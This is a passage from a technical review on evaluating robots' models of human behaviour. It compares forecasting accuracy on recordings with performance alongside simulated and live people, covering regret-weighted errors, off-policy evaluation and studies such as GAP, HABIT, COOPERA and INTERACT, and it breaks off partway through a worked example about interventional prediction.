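Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, asked whether small gains in accuracy on recordings are worth having. They trained several neural forecasters on four driving datasets and tested them on a fifth, nuPlan, which was not used in training. They also used each forecaster's predictions as input to two planners in 50 simulated scenes where the car had to interact with other road users. One planner uses only the most probable forecast. The other prepares separate plans for several forecasts and delays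 choosing between them. In the table, the error is the ADE of the best of six forecasts on the nuPlan recordings, and the percentages are collision rates.

| Forecaster | Error (m) | Score with single-forecast planner | Score with contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of others' paths | 0 | 0.746 (12%) | 0.881 (2%) |
| Wayformer | 0.57 | 0.654 (14%) | 0.837 (6%) |
| MTR, 65.2 million parameters | 0.64 | 0.697 (12%) | 0.818 (8%) |
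| MTR-Mini, 9.3 million parameters | 0.64 | 0.697 (16%) | 0.850 (2%) |
| Simple extrapolation of current motion | 1.85–3.00 | 0.697 (18%) | 0.748 (4%) |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, yet it matched MTR with one planner and beat it with the other. MTR was 4 centimetres more accurate on recordings from the training datasets and in the simulated scenes, but no more accurate on the nuPlan recordings. Differences in collisions are weak evidence because with 50 scenes, 2% is one scene and 8% is four. The choice of planner mattered more. Simple extrapolation did as well as MTR with the planner that uses one forecast, but worst of all with the planner that can use several.

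The stability of forecasts may matter as well as their accuracy. The forecaster whose output jumped most from one moment to the next scored among the lowest with the single-forecast planner. Bouzidi and colleagues describe a scene in which such jumps made the car drive jerkily. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between stability and driving performance, but they used other planners.

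Despite the paper's title, the simulation is only partly closed-loop. The car could leave its recorded path, but the other road users followed theirs whatever it did. Bouzidi and colleagues chose this so that every forecaster was tested on the same traffic. The car's own driving can therefore put a forecaster in unfamiliar situations, but the simulation leaves out any change in how people respond to the car. Such changes are much of what engineers need to measure for a robot that hands objects to people.

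Low prediction error around people who respond to the robot does not show that the robot is useful. The shelf robot that always reaches left makes people easy to predict. A robot that never moves may make them even easier to predict, so its forecasts can be excellent even though it contributes nothing to the task.

### Errors weighted by their consequences

Many prediction errors do no harm because they do not change what the robot does. If a robot at the shelf predicts with 60% confidence that the person will take the right-hand object, it reaches left. It would also reach left at 90%, although that forecast may be much better. Engineers can therefore score the robot's decision instead of the forecast.

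Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, do this with regret, the difference between the reward the robot could have had and the reward it got. If the robot took action $\hat a_R$ and the person did $\hat a_H$, then

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{a_R} R(a_R, \hat a_H) - R(\hat a_R, \hat a_H)$$

where $R$ is the robot's reward. Suppose that a clash at the shelf is worth 0 and a smooth exchange 1. If the robot reaches left and the person does too, the regret is 1, because reaching right would have been worth 1. If the person takes the right-hand object, the regret is 0, however poor the forecast was.

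Rewards are hard to compare between scenes. In one driving simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, a car collided after wrongly predicting that a stopped truck would pull away, and its regret was 11.4. In another, the car swerved hard at an intersection to avoid traffic, and its regret was 11.7, although most people would call the collision worse. The researchers therefore replace each reward with the probability that the robot's planner would choose that action given what the others actually did. This puts regret between 0 and 1 and gives the collision the higher regret, at 0.56 against 0.34 for the swerve. The new version also works for planners that have no explicit reward.

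Nakamura and colleagues ranked 96 simulated driving scenes by each measure and took the worst 20. The list based on ADE overlapped by only 35% with the lists based on regret. In one scene with a high ADE, the forecaster kept predicting that a distant vehicle would change lanes, which did not affect the robot. The two versions of regret agreed on 95% of scenes, so the probability version seems to add little where a sensible reward exists. They also tested regret on a wheeled robot that met a walking person. Regret was 0.307 when a wrong forecast led to a collision, 0.053 when a wrong forecast did not matter, and 0.078 when the forecast was right.

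Scenes with high regret also made good training data. Retraining the forecaster on the 20 scenes with the highest regret reduced the collision cost in difficult test scenes from 10.8 to 3.8. Retraining on 20 random scenes reduced it only to 7.2, and retraining on all 76 available scenes reduced it to 1.2. Only three of the test scenes were difficult, so these figures are rough.

Regret is calculated by varying the robot's actions while keeping the person's fixed, which is a bigger problem in collaboration than in traffic. Suppose the robot waits while the person takes the pepper. If the person's actions stay fixed, the robot would have done better by reaching for the can at the same time, so its regret is positive. But the person might have stopped to let the arm pass, and then the robot would have gained nothing by moving. To measure the loss correctly, engineers would need to know how the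 person would have responded to the other action, which is what the human model is supposed to predict. Nakamura and colleagues leave collaborative manipulation to future work.

Jiang and colleagues apply regret to a different choice, that of a human model for training a robot in simulation. Engineers often choose the model whose movements most resemble recorded ones. The regret of a similarity measure is then

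$$\text{Regret} = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{chosen}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}$$

where $R_{\text{chosen}}$ is the performance of a robot trained with the model that scores best on that measure. A regret of 0 means that the measure led to the best model and 1 that it led to the worst. The team trained robots with six models of a person handing over an object, and tested each robot with six models fitted to other people.

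No measure worked reliably in both of the team's tasks, handover and driving. The Fréchet distance between the simulated and recorded movements, a common measure, led to the worst handover model with all 14 ways of representing the movements. Judging by the published scores, this model learns the movements of recorded givers and produces variations on them without reacting to the robot. Its lack of reaction cannot fully explain the poor result, because another model that does not react, and moves the hand along parts of an ellipse, had a regret of only 0.07. Density, a measure that gives higher scores to samples that fall where recorded ones are common, did well for handovers, with a regret of 0.07 or less, but its regret in the driving task was often between 0.44 and 0.61.

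These results come only from simulation, and the robots' performance was averaged over simulated givers, some of them quite unlike people. The formula also divides by the range between the best and worst models, so a regret of 1 could mean a small loss if all the models performed similarly. Still, the study gives engineers reason to doubt whether the most lifelike model on recordings will train the best robot.

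### Reweighting old recordings for a new policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from recordings made under an old one. Its simplest form, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often. If recording $i$ shows situation $s_i$, action $a_i$ and outcome $y_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i\mid s_i)}\,y_i$$

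At the shelf, the recorded partner reached left 80% of the time and the robot will do so 20% of the time. Recordings of a leftward reach get a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, and those of a rightward reach get $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The person took the right-hand object after a leftward reach in 72% of all recordings and after a rightward reach in 2%. The estimate is therefore

$$0.25 \times 0.72 + 4 \times 0.02 = 0.26$$

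This is the correct share beside the robot, and nobody had to run the robot to find it.

The price is precision. Of 100 recordings, 80 now count for little and 20 count for a great deal. A common rule of thumb for how much information remains is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\frac{(80\times 0.25 + 20\times 4)^2}{80\times 0.25^2 + 20\times 4^2} = \frac{10{,}000}{325} \approx 31$$

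The 100 recordings are about as informative as 31 made with the new robot, though the figure depends on what engineers want to estimate. The loss grows quickly with the length of the task because the weights of successive actions multiply. For a task of five independent reaches in a row, engineers need about 363 recordings to match one run with the new robot.

If the recorded partner never reached right, reweighting cannot work. Every recording then has a weight of $0.2/1 = 0.2$, and the estimate is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ instead of 0.26. The weights should average about 1, so an average of 0.2 is a clear warning. Many engineers divide by the sum of the weights to make estimates steadier, but here that would remove the warning and raise the estimate to 0.9. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, concludes that off-policy evaluation can help choose between policies but cannot validate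 behaviour that the recordings do not cover.

Reweighting also assumes that people still respond as they did in the recordings. Suppose that people working beside the robot take the right-hand object after only 50% of its leftward reaches, instead of the recorded 90%. The true share is then $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, but the estimate stays at 0.26. No choice of weights can correct this, because the new response is not in the data.

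The method works best when a computer chose the recorded actions at random. *Learning to Call* (2025), a field trial of phone calls about maternal health, chose among seven time slots at random for one group, so each slot had a known probability of 1/7. From 25,109 calls, the researchers estimated that people would answer 43.6% of calls if each person were called in the slot in which they had answered most often before. People had answered slightly more of the randomly timed calls, at 44.8%. Recordings of human partners don't include such probabilities, so engineers have to estimate them. The estimates will be wrong if the partner was reacting to cues that the recording leaves out.

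Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration Through Off-Policy Evaluation*, use these methods to design a robot's learning problem. They train a policy from recordings for each candidate set of inputs, estimate how well each policy would do, and keep the best. Besides importance sampling, they use fitted Q-evaluation. This method learns from the recordings how much reward tends to follow each action, then averages those values over the actions the new policy would take. It avoids the very large weights that importance sampling can produce, but it can be biased if the learned rewards are wrong.

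The first test of the estimates used a simulated lunar lander, where the true performance is known. Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation both ranked the policies correctly within each of two groups, one trained by trial and error and one from recordings. However, the estimated values were far off. For a policy with a true return of 119, importance sampling gave 68 and fitted Q-evaluation gave 9,247. Some comparisons between the groups were also wrong. Importance sampling gave 65 to a policy whose true return was −9, but only 63 to the best policy overall, whose true return was 139.

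The team then studied people doing four computer tasks at once, such as tracking a target and managing fuel. The "robot" was software that could take over one task at a time. Using recordings of nine people, the team chose inputs that describe the tasks and the person's physical state, such as heart rate. In a live study, 19 people worked with a rule-based assistant and with one of two learned assistants, only one of which kept learning during the session. With the learned assistant that stayed fixed, people tracked the target more accurately than with the rule-based one and responded faster to system faults, in 9.1 seconds on average against 12.4. But fuel management failed 10.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the rule-based assistant.

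Singh and colleagues see this as support for their method, but the live study did not try the rejected inputs with people, so it could not show whether off-policy evaluation, the method's central step, had picked the best ones. The estimates for the best policy and a random one also differed by only 2.4%. A direct test would run several of the candidates live and check whether the estimated ranking holds.

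### Separating covariate shift from response shift

Engineers cannot tell from any of these scores alone why a human model has got worse. If they can record people interacting with a robot under two different policies, they can divide the change in the model's prediction error into a part due to changes in the situations people face and a part due to changes in how people respond to them. They must count the robot's action as part of the situation, or a change in the robot's policy will look like a change in how people respond.

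1. Have the same people do the same tasks with both policies, in random order. Record each situation, the robot's action and the person's response.
2. Set aside any combination of situation and robot action that occurred under only one policy, because the recordings cannot show whether people's response to it changed.
3. Compute the forecaster's error on recordings under A that it did not train on.
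4. Reweight those recordings so that each combination is as common as under B, and compute the error again. Counting is enough for a few combinations. For continuous movements, engineers can train a classifier to tell A's recordings from B's by situation and robot action alone, and use its odds as weights.
5. Compute the error on the recordings under B. The change from step 3 to step 4 is due to covariate shift, and the change from step 4 to step 5 to response shift.

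Suppose that at the shelf, policy A reaches left 80% of the time and policy B 20%. People also take the right-hand object after 70% of leftward reaches under B, compared with 90% under A. Two forecasters then have the following errors.

| | Always predicts the right-hand object | Predicts the object the robot leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Error under A | 26% | 10% |
| Error under A, reweighted to match B | 74% | 10% |
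| Error under B | 78% | 14% |

The response shift adds 4 percentage points to both errors. The other 48 points in the first column come from the robot's new habits. Engineers can remove these with the old recordings by making the forecast depend on the robot's action, but they need new recordings to learn people's new response.

Detecting the response shift takes more data than the table suggests. With 100 recordings under each policy, engineers would compare 80 leftward reaches under A with 20 under B. The difference of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty is larger still because repeated responses from one person are not independent. If both policies occasionally choose an action at random, more combinations will appear under both.

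An apparent response shift may also arise because people have grown used to the robot by the time they encounter the second policy, or because the two policies differ in some unrecorded detail, such as how sharply the arm brakes. Randomising the order of the policies keeps familiarity from biasing the comparison on average. Repeating the first policy at the end also shows how large the effect of familiarity is, since a change of policy alone cannot explain a different response to the same policy.

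## How much performance is lost when people can respond?

Few studies of collaboration test the same robot both on recordings and with someone who can respond to it. Patel and Chernova did this with simulated users, and the scores of two existing household methods fell from above 0.6 on recordings to below 0.3. Studies with live people report much smaller losses, but most of them varied the person's appearance or routine rather than their responses to the robot.

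### A simulated home that reacts

Patel and Chernova's experiment uses HOMER+, a dataset of several weeks in three simulated households, based on crowdsourced daily routines. The routines run in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. Each day is a list of object movements, such as a bowl going from the cupboard to the table at 8:10 and the milk following at 8:20. The robot gets no instructions. It watches for five days and then tries to move objects before the user has to.

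The experiment has two kinds of user. The scripted user keeps to the routine, skips any move the robot has already made, and fetches an object from wherever the robot left it. The other user is a language model, gpt-4o-mini, which is given the day's events so far and the moves the person has planned for the next two hours. If the robot's action on an object doesn't match the next planned move for that object, the model decides whether to leave the object, put it back, or carry it to where the person will need it.

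Both existing methods predict how the home will change and act on the prediction. SLaTe-PRO forecasts one state after another and carries out the moves it is confident about. STREAK forecasts from the current state alone and uses continual learning, which limits how far each round of training can change the model. Each method retrains every five days on all past data, including the robot's own moves.

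Suppose that the original routine contains $N$ moves. The robot saves the user $s$ of them, leaves $n$ unaffected, and makes $c$ harder because the object is in the wrong place. The user also makes $u$ extra moves to put things back. The measures are then

$$\text{net saved} = \frac{s-u}{N}, \qquad \text{perturbed} = \frac{c}{N}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2s}{2s+u+c+n}$$

If a day has 60 moves and a robot saves 20 of them, perturbs 10 and causes 5 extra, its net savings are 25%, its perturbed share is 17% and its F1 is 0.47.

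On recordings, SLaTe-PRO had an F1 of 0.634 and STREAK 0.677. The table shows results for the reactive home, including those of a plain language model that predicts the user's next moves from a log of recent days, GAP (Patel and Chernova's own method), and an oracle that knows the user's future moves and acts one time step ahead.

| | Net saved, scripted user | Perturbed | F1 | Net saved, language-model user | Perturbed | F1 |
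|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 11.8% | 0.264 | 2.1% | 18.1% | 0.216 |
| STREAK | 20.3% | 48.3% | 0.296 | −159.9% | 10.6% | 0.002 |
| Plain language model | 19.5% | 25.2% | 0.310 | −174.5% | 62.1% | 0.076 |
| GAP | 30.8% | 10.1% | 0.452 | 17.7% | 11.7% | 0.388 |
| Oracle | 51.3% | 8.8% | 0.651 | 44.4% | 8.2% | 0.617 |

The fall in F1 overstates how much performance is lost, because the highest achievable score is lower in the reactive home than on recordings. Even the oracle, which knows the user's plans perfectly, scores lower there than STREAK does on recordings. It can't save every move because users often move several things in the same time step. SLaTe-PRO did well on recordings but still does poorly in the reactive home, where it reaches 41% of the oracle's F1 with the scripted user and 35% with the language-model user.

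How much the robot helps also depends a lot on the user. The scripted user never puts anything back, so a robot's net savings cannot fall below zero however many useless moves it makes. The language-model user can undo those moves. STREAK saves the scripted user a fifth of the work but more than doubles the work for the language-model user. Its low share of perturbed moves with the language-model user does not indicate good performance, because an object that the user has already put back is no longer in the wrong place.

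Even with the scripted user, whether STREAK helps depends on how annoying it is to find things in the wrong place. For every 100 moves in the routine, it saves about 20 and makes 48 harder. If a correction adds more trouble than 0.42 of a normal move, the robot is a burden overall. This threshold is 1.4 moves for SLaTe-PRO and 3.0 for GAP. Patel and Chernova don't set a value for the added trouble because it varies with the task and the person.

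### What GAP does differently

GAP stands for grounding, anticipation and planning. A language model first sorts each day's moves into goals, such as making breakfast or washing the dishes. For each goal, GAP builds a graph of the moves that tend to follow one another, with their probabilities and usual timing. During the day it keeps 1,000 weighted guesses about which goals the user is pursuing and updates them after every move. A separate network predicts which goal will come next and when.

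The planner collects the moves that these predictions suggest and checks three things about each: whether an earlier step with the same object is still outstanding, whether it is too early to make the move, and whether the user has accepted such placements before. After the user rejects a placement, GAP avoids repeating it that day. GAP also learns how far ahead to act. The lead time starts at 30 minutes, grows after a success and shrinks by twice as much after a rejection. It should therefore settle where users reject about a third of the placements.

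Patel and Chernova give two reasons why this works better. First, if the robot fetches the bowl, the user is still making breakfast, so GAP's estimate of the goal still holds and it can continue with the remaining steps. A model that predicts moves directly from the state of the home has to work from a situation that never occurred in the original recordings, in which the bowl arrived without the user. Second, GAP learns from the user's reactions, which the older methods have no mechanism to do.

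Patel and Chernova compare only complete methods, so the experiment does not show how much each part contributes. The language model alone is clearly not enough, as the plain version made 174.5% more work for the language-model user. GAP's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because its designers also built the test and set GAP's confidence threshold to the value that gave the best F1.

GAP also does better with goals the user has already begun. With the scripted user, 80% of its moves towards a current goal were correct, compared with 64% of its moves to prepare for a later one. With the language-model user, the figures were 62% and 53%.

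### Retraining on days that include the robot

A robot that retrains on data from days when it acted learns partly from its own mistakes. To see how much this matters, Patel and Chernova also had each robot watch the scripted user without acting until the last five days. The robot then trained only on routines it had not disturbed, and first encountered the effects of its own actions during the test.

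SLaTe-PRO saved 24.2% of moves under these conditions, compared with 16.6% when it had acted and retrained throughout. Its F1 was 0.345, compared with 0.264. Most of the fall in F1 from 0.634 therefore appears even with clean training data, and retraining on mixed data adds to it. GAP saved 36.1% of moves, compared with 30.8%, but it perturbed more of the user's moves (16.0%, compared with 10.1%), perhaps because it had not yet learned which placements the user would reject.

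STREAK did much worse when its training data did not include its own actions. It saved only 0.4% of moves and perturbed 66.3%, compared with 20.3% and 48.3% when the data did include them. Patel and Chernova attribute the better result to STREAK's continual learning, which seems to have helped it adapt to a home that the robot was changing. The share of perturbed moves varied so much between the three households (standard deviation 57.4 percentage points) that the average does not describe any one of them well.

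Deleting the robot's bad moves before retraining made performance worse when Patel and Chernova tried it with the scripted user. They trained only on the user's actions and the robot actions that the user accepted, and net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points while perturbed moves rose by 19.1 points. They suggest that removing wrong robot actions makes the training data less like the situations the robot meets in use.

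If a robot wrongly puts a bowl in the sink, the user has to carry it to the table. If engineers then delete the robot's move but keep the user's, the training data show the user taking a bowl from the sink at breakfast time, with no record of how it got there. The model may learn that bowls in the sink belong on the table, and never that the robot should have left the bowl alone. DAgger likewise trains a policy on the situations that its own errors create.

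Patel and Chernova report this test while discussing STREAK. If the figures are STREAK's, deleting the rejected actions left it with net savings of 6.0% and a perturbed share of 67.4%, close to its results without any training on its own actions.

### How far the simulated losses can be trusted

The prompt for the language-model user is inconsistent. One instruction allows the user to put an object back if they have no foreseeable use for it. But in two of the worked examples the user leaves such objects where they are, and the final instruction allows the user to put things back only if leaving them would do harm. The results for STREAK and the plain language model depend on how often the user undoes a move, so a different reading of the prompt could change these results considerably.

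STREAK's loss also depends on an arbitrary limit. Patel and Chernova capped STREAK at two actions per time step with the language-model user, because its behaviour otherwise ran out of control. If each step lasts ten minutes, as in the daily logs, the cap allows 216 robot moves between 6 am and midnight, compared with 62 and 68 user moves on the paper's sample days. The figure of −159.9% shows that the robot was harmful, but doesn't measure how harmful it would have been without the cap.

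Other simplifications could make the robots look better or worse than they would in real homes. The simulated users never adopt new goals, so the experiment leaves out the extra value that people might gain from time the robot saves them. The experiment counts every move equally, whether the object is a spoon or a full pan. With only three households, the averages are weak evidence about other homes. Patel and Chernova call for studies with real users to check the language model's responses.

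### New clothes and new bodies

*HABIT* provides evidence from live people, but about a different kind of change. It recorded 164 hours of one person working across a table from a pair of robot arms steered by a second person. It then used about 200 recordings per task to train two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A trial succeeded only if the robot completed every step, followed the order and cues of the joint task, and did not touch the person or anything they were holding.

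The better of the two models, π0.5, succeeded in 75.8% of trials across six tasks when it worked with a person it had seen in training who wore a familiar colour. Its success rate was 65.0% when the same person wore an unfamiliar colour, and 64.2% with two unfamiliar people of different builds. Failures rose by almost half in both cases, but with 120 trials per condition, the losses of around 11 percentage points are only about two standard errors, which makes them hard to distinguish from chance.

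Most of the added failures came from handling objects badly. The robot avoided the person's arms and waited for its turn about as well as before. The main exception was that it more often chose the wrong object when someone with an unfamiliar build pointed. In the sorting task, the success rate stayed at 65% with a new background and with two people instead of one, although each figure comes from only 20 trials.

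These results concern covariate shift in the camera images and don't test whether people respond differently. To keep behaviour as steady as possible, people followed a set protocol in every condition. In the sorting task, for example, it specified the order in which they picked up the bottles. The starting figure of 75.8% also comes from live trials, so it already includes any performance the policy lost in moving from recordings to a live partner. The study has no score on recordings with which to measure that loss.

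*HABIT* comes closer to answering this question by comparing its main policies with others trained on recordings made without a person. The same operator performed four of the tasks alone to make these recordings. Beside a live person, the policies trained on them fell furthest behind the main ones when both partners reached into the same space, because the robot had to react to the person's arm and the solo recordings contained none. The two sets of policies performed almost equally when the robot had to pick up a donut whose position the written instruction gave, so it did not have to react to the person.

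### People who take longer than expected

People can also differ from the recordings by taking longer to act. In early recordings for *HABIT*, the person pointed as soon as the instruction arrived, and the robot trained on them started moving before anyone had pointed. The team then varied the delay before pointing, up to 30 seconds, and the new policy waited for as long as four minutes. However, it also waited for a gesture in a storage task where nobody was present. Adding recordings without a person fixed this.

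*Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how such false starts arise. Many robot policies predict a short sequence of movements at once. The policy in this paper predicted 16 movements at ten per second, or 1.6 seconds of action. Suppose a person in a recording holds out a hand and the robot starts to hand over a screwdriver. An image taken one second earlier shows the person still busy, but the movements paired with it in training already include the start of the handover. The model therefore learns to sometimes start the handover while the person is still busy.

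The problem grows if people are slower than they were in the recordings. The robot executed eight movements before planning again, so it made a new plan every 0.8 seconds. As a hypothetical example, if each plan had a 2% chance of starting the handover too early, there would be a 78% chance of at least one false start during a one-minute wait. A model that makes few errors on short recorded waits can therefore still work poorly with someone who is slow.

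Xu and colleagues reduced the problem by steering the robot's planned movements while it was running, without retraining it. Sixteen people who assembled a radio with the robot worked faster and had fewer failures with the steered version than with an unsteered version that replanned more often. This is good evidence that steering helps with live users, but the study did not compare the robot's performance on recordings with its performance in live use.

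In earlier trials, Xu and colleagues paired the robot with someone who was not in the training data. The policy based on π0.5 completed every step in all 40 trials of two assembly tasks, which suggests that a new partner need not seriously reduce performance. A different model, trained from scratch on the same recordings, did worse when the person could choose whether to attach the back or the seat of a small chair first. It succeeded with only one of the two orders, although the training data contained both equally often.

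### Live people and their routines

*COOPERA* compares simulated, recorded and live people most directly. The robot watches someone do the first task of each hour, such as fetching a yoga mat, and predicts what else would help. At the end of the day, the person tells it which suggestions were useful, and the robot retrains. Six people took part in the recorded and live conditions. The table gives the robot's success on the last day, from 0 to 1.

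| | Same person, same home | Same person, new home each day | Three people in turn, same home | Three people in turn, three homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 0.505 | 0.465 | 0.439 | 0.344 |
| Recorded routines of real people | 0.498 | 0.471 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Live people | 0.488 | 0.467 | 0.431 | 0.349 |

Within each column, the scores differ by at most 0.027. Changing homes and partners made much more difference, though the robot also had fewer days to get to know each person when it worked with three of them. In a further test with simulated people, a robot that knew the person but not the home scored 0.465, and one that knew the home but not the person scored 0.343. The corresponding scores without any earlier training were 0.269 and 0.258.

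The close agreement may come partly from the set-up. A language model turned the recorded participants' intentions into specific tasks, just as it did for the simulated people. The live participants typed their choices and picked objects and movements from lists the system had selected for them. These steps may have removed much of what makes real people harder to predict. The researchers also concluded that the live participants followed their usual routines from memory.

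More importantly, a wrong suggestion had few consequences. The robot's score depends on whether its suggestions suit the tasks the person has in mind for that hour. In the simulated version, the language model chooses the person's next intention from their character, the time of day and what they have done so far, but it is not told what the robot did. *COOPERA* therefore shows that a robot can learn the routines of live people about as well as those of simulated ones, but not whether the robot's help would change those routines or whether the robot could cope if they changed.

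*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) studies people who change their goals partway through a task. The task takes 28.7 steps on average with perfect help, and the proposed robot needed few extra steps with any of three kinds of simulated person. But the simulated people switched goals at random, not in response to the robot. The only participant in the live test was one of the researchers.

People may also fail to respond because they have not seen what the robot did. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (Hsu, Defranco and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a cooking game where the screen hides everything outside the player's view. A conventional robot might put an onion on the chopping board while the player is looking elsewhere, and the player then fetches another. The paper's robot plans for a player who sees only 120 degrees and needs a moment to notice something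 new. It will walk beside the player for three time steps to show them the onion before putting it down. In a user study, this reduced interruptions and redundant actions compared with a robot that planned for a player who sees everything. Both robots used hand-built models of the player, so the study shows the effect of one wrong assumption about people rather than the performance lost when a robot moves from recorded to live behaviour.

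Patel and Chernova's language-model user learns of each unexpected robot action straight away, which is the same assumption the conventional robot makes. The scripted user is more realistic in this respect, since it deals with a misplaced bowl only when it needs it. Real users would probably notice some actions straight away and others only later, depending on whether they were in the room.

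## Can a model learn how people respond to a robot?

A model of human behaviour can predict how people respond to a robot only if it takes the robot's action as an input and trains on recordings of people responding to such actions. Few such recordings exist, because making them requires first building a robot that can work safely beside people. In 2023, Kedia and colleagues proposed INTERACT to address this shortage. It learns how people respond mainly from recordings of pairs of people.

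### Learning from pairs of people

A marginal forecaster learns by maximising the average log-probability of the movements people made, given the recent history of the scene:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(z_H \mid \phi)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. INTERACT maximises the same quantity with the partner's action added:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(z_H \mid \phi, a_R)\big]$$

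Kedia and colleagues minimise the squared distance between the forecast poses and the recorded ones, and the forecast that does this best is an average. If people who start from the same posture take the can half the time and the pepper half the time, a marginal model does best by forecasting a hand midway between the two, where nobody reaches. A model that is given the robot arm's destination averages only over episodes in which the arm went there, so the forecast hand moves towards the remaining object.

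The network is a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of its input matter for each output. It encodes the past second of both partners' movement, then uses the partner's pose one second in the future to look up the relevant parts of that history. An earlier network for forecasting several people used the last pose of the person being forecast for this lookup. Kedia and colleagues changed nothing else, so any difference between the two networks' results is probably due to that change.

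The team first trained the model on about 40 hours of single people moving, which it used to make artificial pairs, and on a few minutes of real pairs. It then added its own Collaborative Manipulation Dataset (CoMaD), in which eight people did three kitchen tasks over 270 episodes of about 30 seconds. They set a table in 70 episodes, handed over objects in 106, and in the other 94 one person stirred a pot while another poured in vegetables. The robot part of CoMaD is much smaller, with 217 episodes of 3 to 15 seconds, or less than an hour in total. It contains the 135 cabinet episodes, 55 in which the robot and the person shared a cart, and 27 in which both reached for objects on a table.

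For the robot recordings, an operator in a motion-capture suit controlled the robot by moving their own hand. Software converted the hand's position, and the direction from wrist to hand, into a position and orientation for the gripper. Each moment of the recording therefore contains the poses of the partner, the robot and the operator whose movement the robot was following.

The team used these matched poses to carry over what the model had learned from pairs of people. INTERACT describes a person by nine upper-body joints and the robot by two points on its gripper, and separate layers turn each description into a vector of the same length. For every matched pair of a robot pose $s_R$ and an operator pose $s_H$, the alignment loss adds the penalty

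$$1 - S_C\big(f_R(s_R),\, f_H(s_H)\big)$$

where $f_R$ and $f_H$ are those layers and $S_C$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. After training, a robot arm reaching for the can should produce nearly the same vector as a human arm reaching for it, so the rest of the network can treat them alike. The loss thereby builds in the hypothesis that people react to both arms alike. If they don't, the robot recordings have to correct it, and there are few of them.

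Kedia and colleagues scored the models by final displacement error after one second, averaged over the joints. They plot the errors without giving the values. The ranking is the same in all three robot tasks. INTERACT had lower errors than the marginal models, and the alignment loss lowered them further. A model trained only on robot recordings did clearly worse. In one handover episode between two people, the marginal model's error rose around each handover, when the receiver's movement depended most on the giver's.

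The evidence is limited because the test set held only a tenth of the episodes, about 22 with the robot and no more than three at the table. Kedia and colleagues split the data by episode, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. The scores come from recordings in which a human operator steered the arm, and the team leaves planning with the forecasts to future work.

INTERACT also receives information about the second it is supposed to forecast. Two hands meet in a handover, so the giver's position one second ahead nearly reveals the receiver's. A robot knows its own plan, so it can supply this input during a live interaction. But the plan it chooses may not relate to the person's behaviour in the same way as a recorded movement does.

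### What the robot's past movement adds

More recent work uses larger comparisons but leaves out the robot's plan. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Lin and Cui, 2026) presents AINet, a model that forecasts the movement of both person and robot from their past movement. The network has one branch for the person and one for the robot. The branches exchange information about details, such as a hand close to the gripper, and about the overall situation, such as the two partners approaching each other. Learned weights set how much each kind of information counts at a given moment.

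AINet's forecasts are still marginal, because they don't depend on where the robot plans to go next. Its second branch even predicts the robot's next movement, which is already available from the robot's planner.

Liu and colleagues tested AINet on robot recordings from CoMaD and on two other datasets, CHICO and HARPER. CHICO shows 20 operators beside robot arms on an assembly line, and HARPER shows 17 people with a four-legged robot. The table gives the average error per joint over the next second, in millimetres. The last column shows how many of seven other methods became more accurate when they also received the robot's movement.

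| | AINet, person's movement only | AINet, person and robot | Best other method | Others that improved with robot data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMaD | 27.88 | 27.30 | 28.10 | 2 of 7 |
| CHICO | 50.49 | 49.35 | 50.37 | 5 of 7 |
| HARPER | 49.56 | 47.71 | 51.60 | 0 of 7 |

Robot data lowered AINet's average error by between 2% and 4%. At the one-second mark, the error fell from 47.1 to 46.7 mm on CoMaD, from 81.0 to 78.7 mm on CHICO and from 103.7 to 100.1 mm on HARPER. Even the largest of these drops, 3.6 mm, would rarely change what a robot arm should do.

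Some of this small gain may not come from the robot's movement, because the version without robot data also lacks the parts of the network that exchange and weigh information. On HARPER, that version's error was 1.85 mm higher than the full model's. Removing the exchange from the full model raised the error by only 0.44 mm, while removing the learned weights raised it to 49.28 mm, almost the error of the version without robot data.

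Average errors may also hide poor forecasts at important moments, such as collisions. In HARPER recordings where people walked backwards and crashed into the robot, adding robot data reduced the forecast error at one second from 224 to 209 mm. This was the largest improvement among the six actions for which Liu and colleagues give separate results, but a forecast that is off by 21 centimetres is still of little use for avoiding a crash. They suggest that better forecasts would let robots wait less and keep smaller safety margins, but they did not test this with a robot. They also did not compare AINet with INTERACT, so it is unclear how much adding a planned action would improve AINet.

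### A recorded action is not a chosen one

An action-conditioned model learns what people did when the recorded partner acted in a certain way, but a planner needs to predict what people will do if it makes the robot act that way. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) makes this distinction for driving. It argues that models conditioned on a recorded future can overestimate how much the robot influences others, and that a planner should treat its own action as an intervention.

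The two questions have different answers when something outside the model's inputs affects both partners. Suppose people at the shelf say which object they want, and choose left and right equally often. They then take that object 90% of the time, whatever the arm does. The operator hears them and steers the arm to the other object 90% of the time. The recordings contain positions but no sound.

In 100 episodes, the arm reaches left 50 times. In 45 of these the person had asked for the right-hand object and in 5 for the left-hand one. If $c$ stands for what the person said, the recordings give

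$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{arm left}) = \sum_c P(\text{right} \mid \text{arm left}, c)\,P(c \mid \text{arm left}) = 0.9\times 0.9 + 0.1\times 0.1 = 0.82$$

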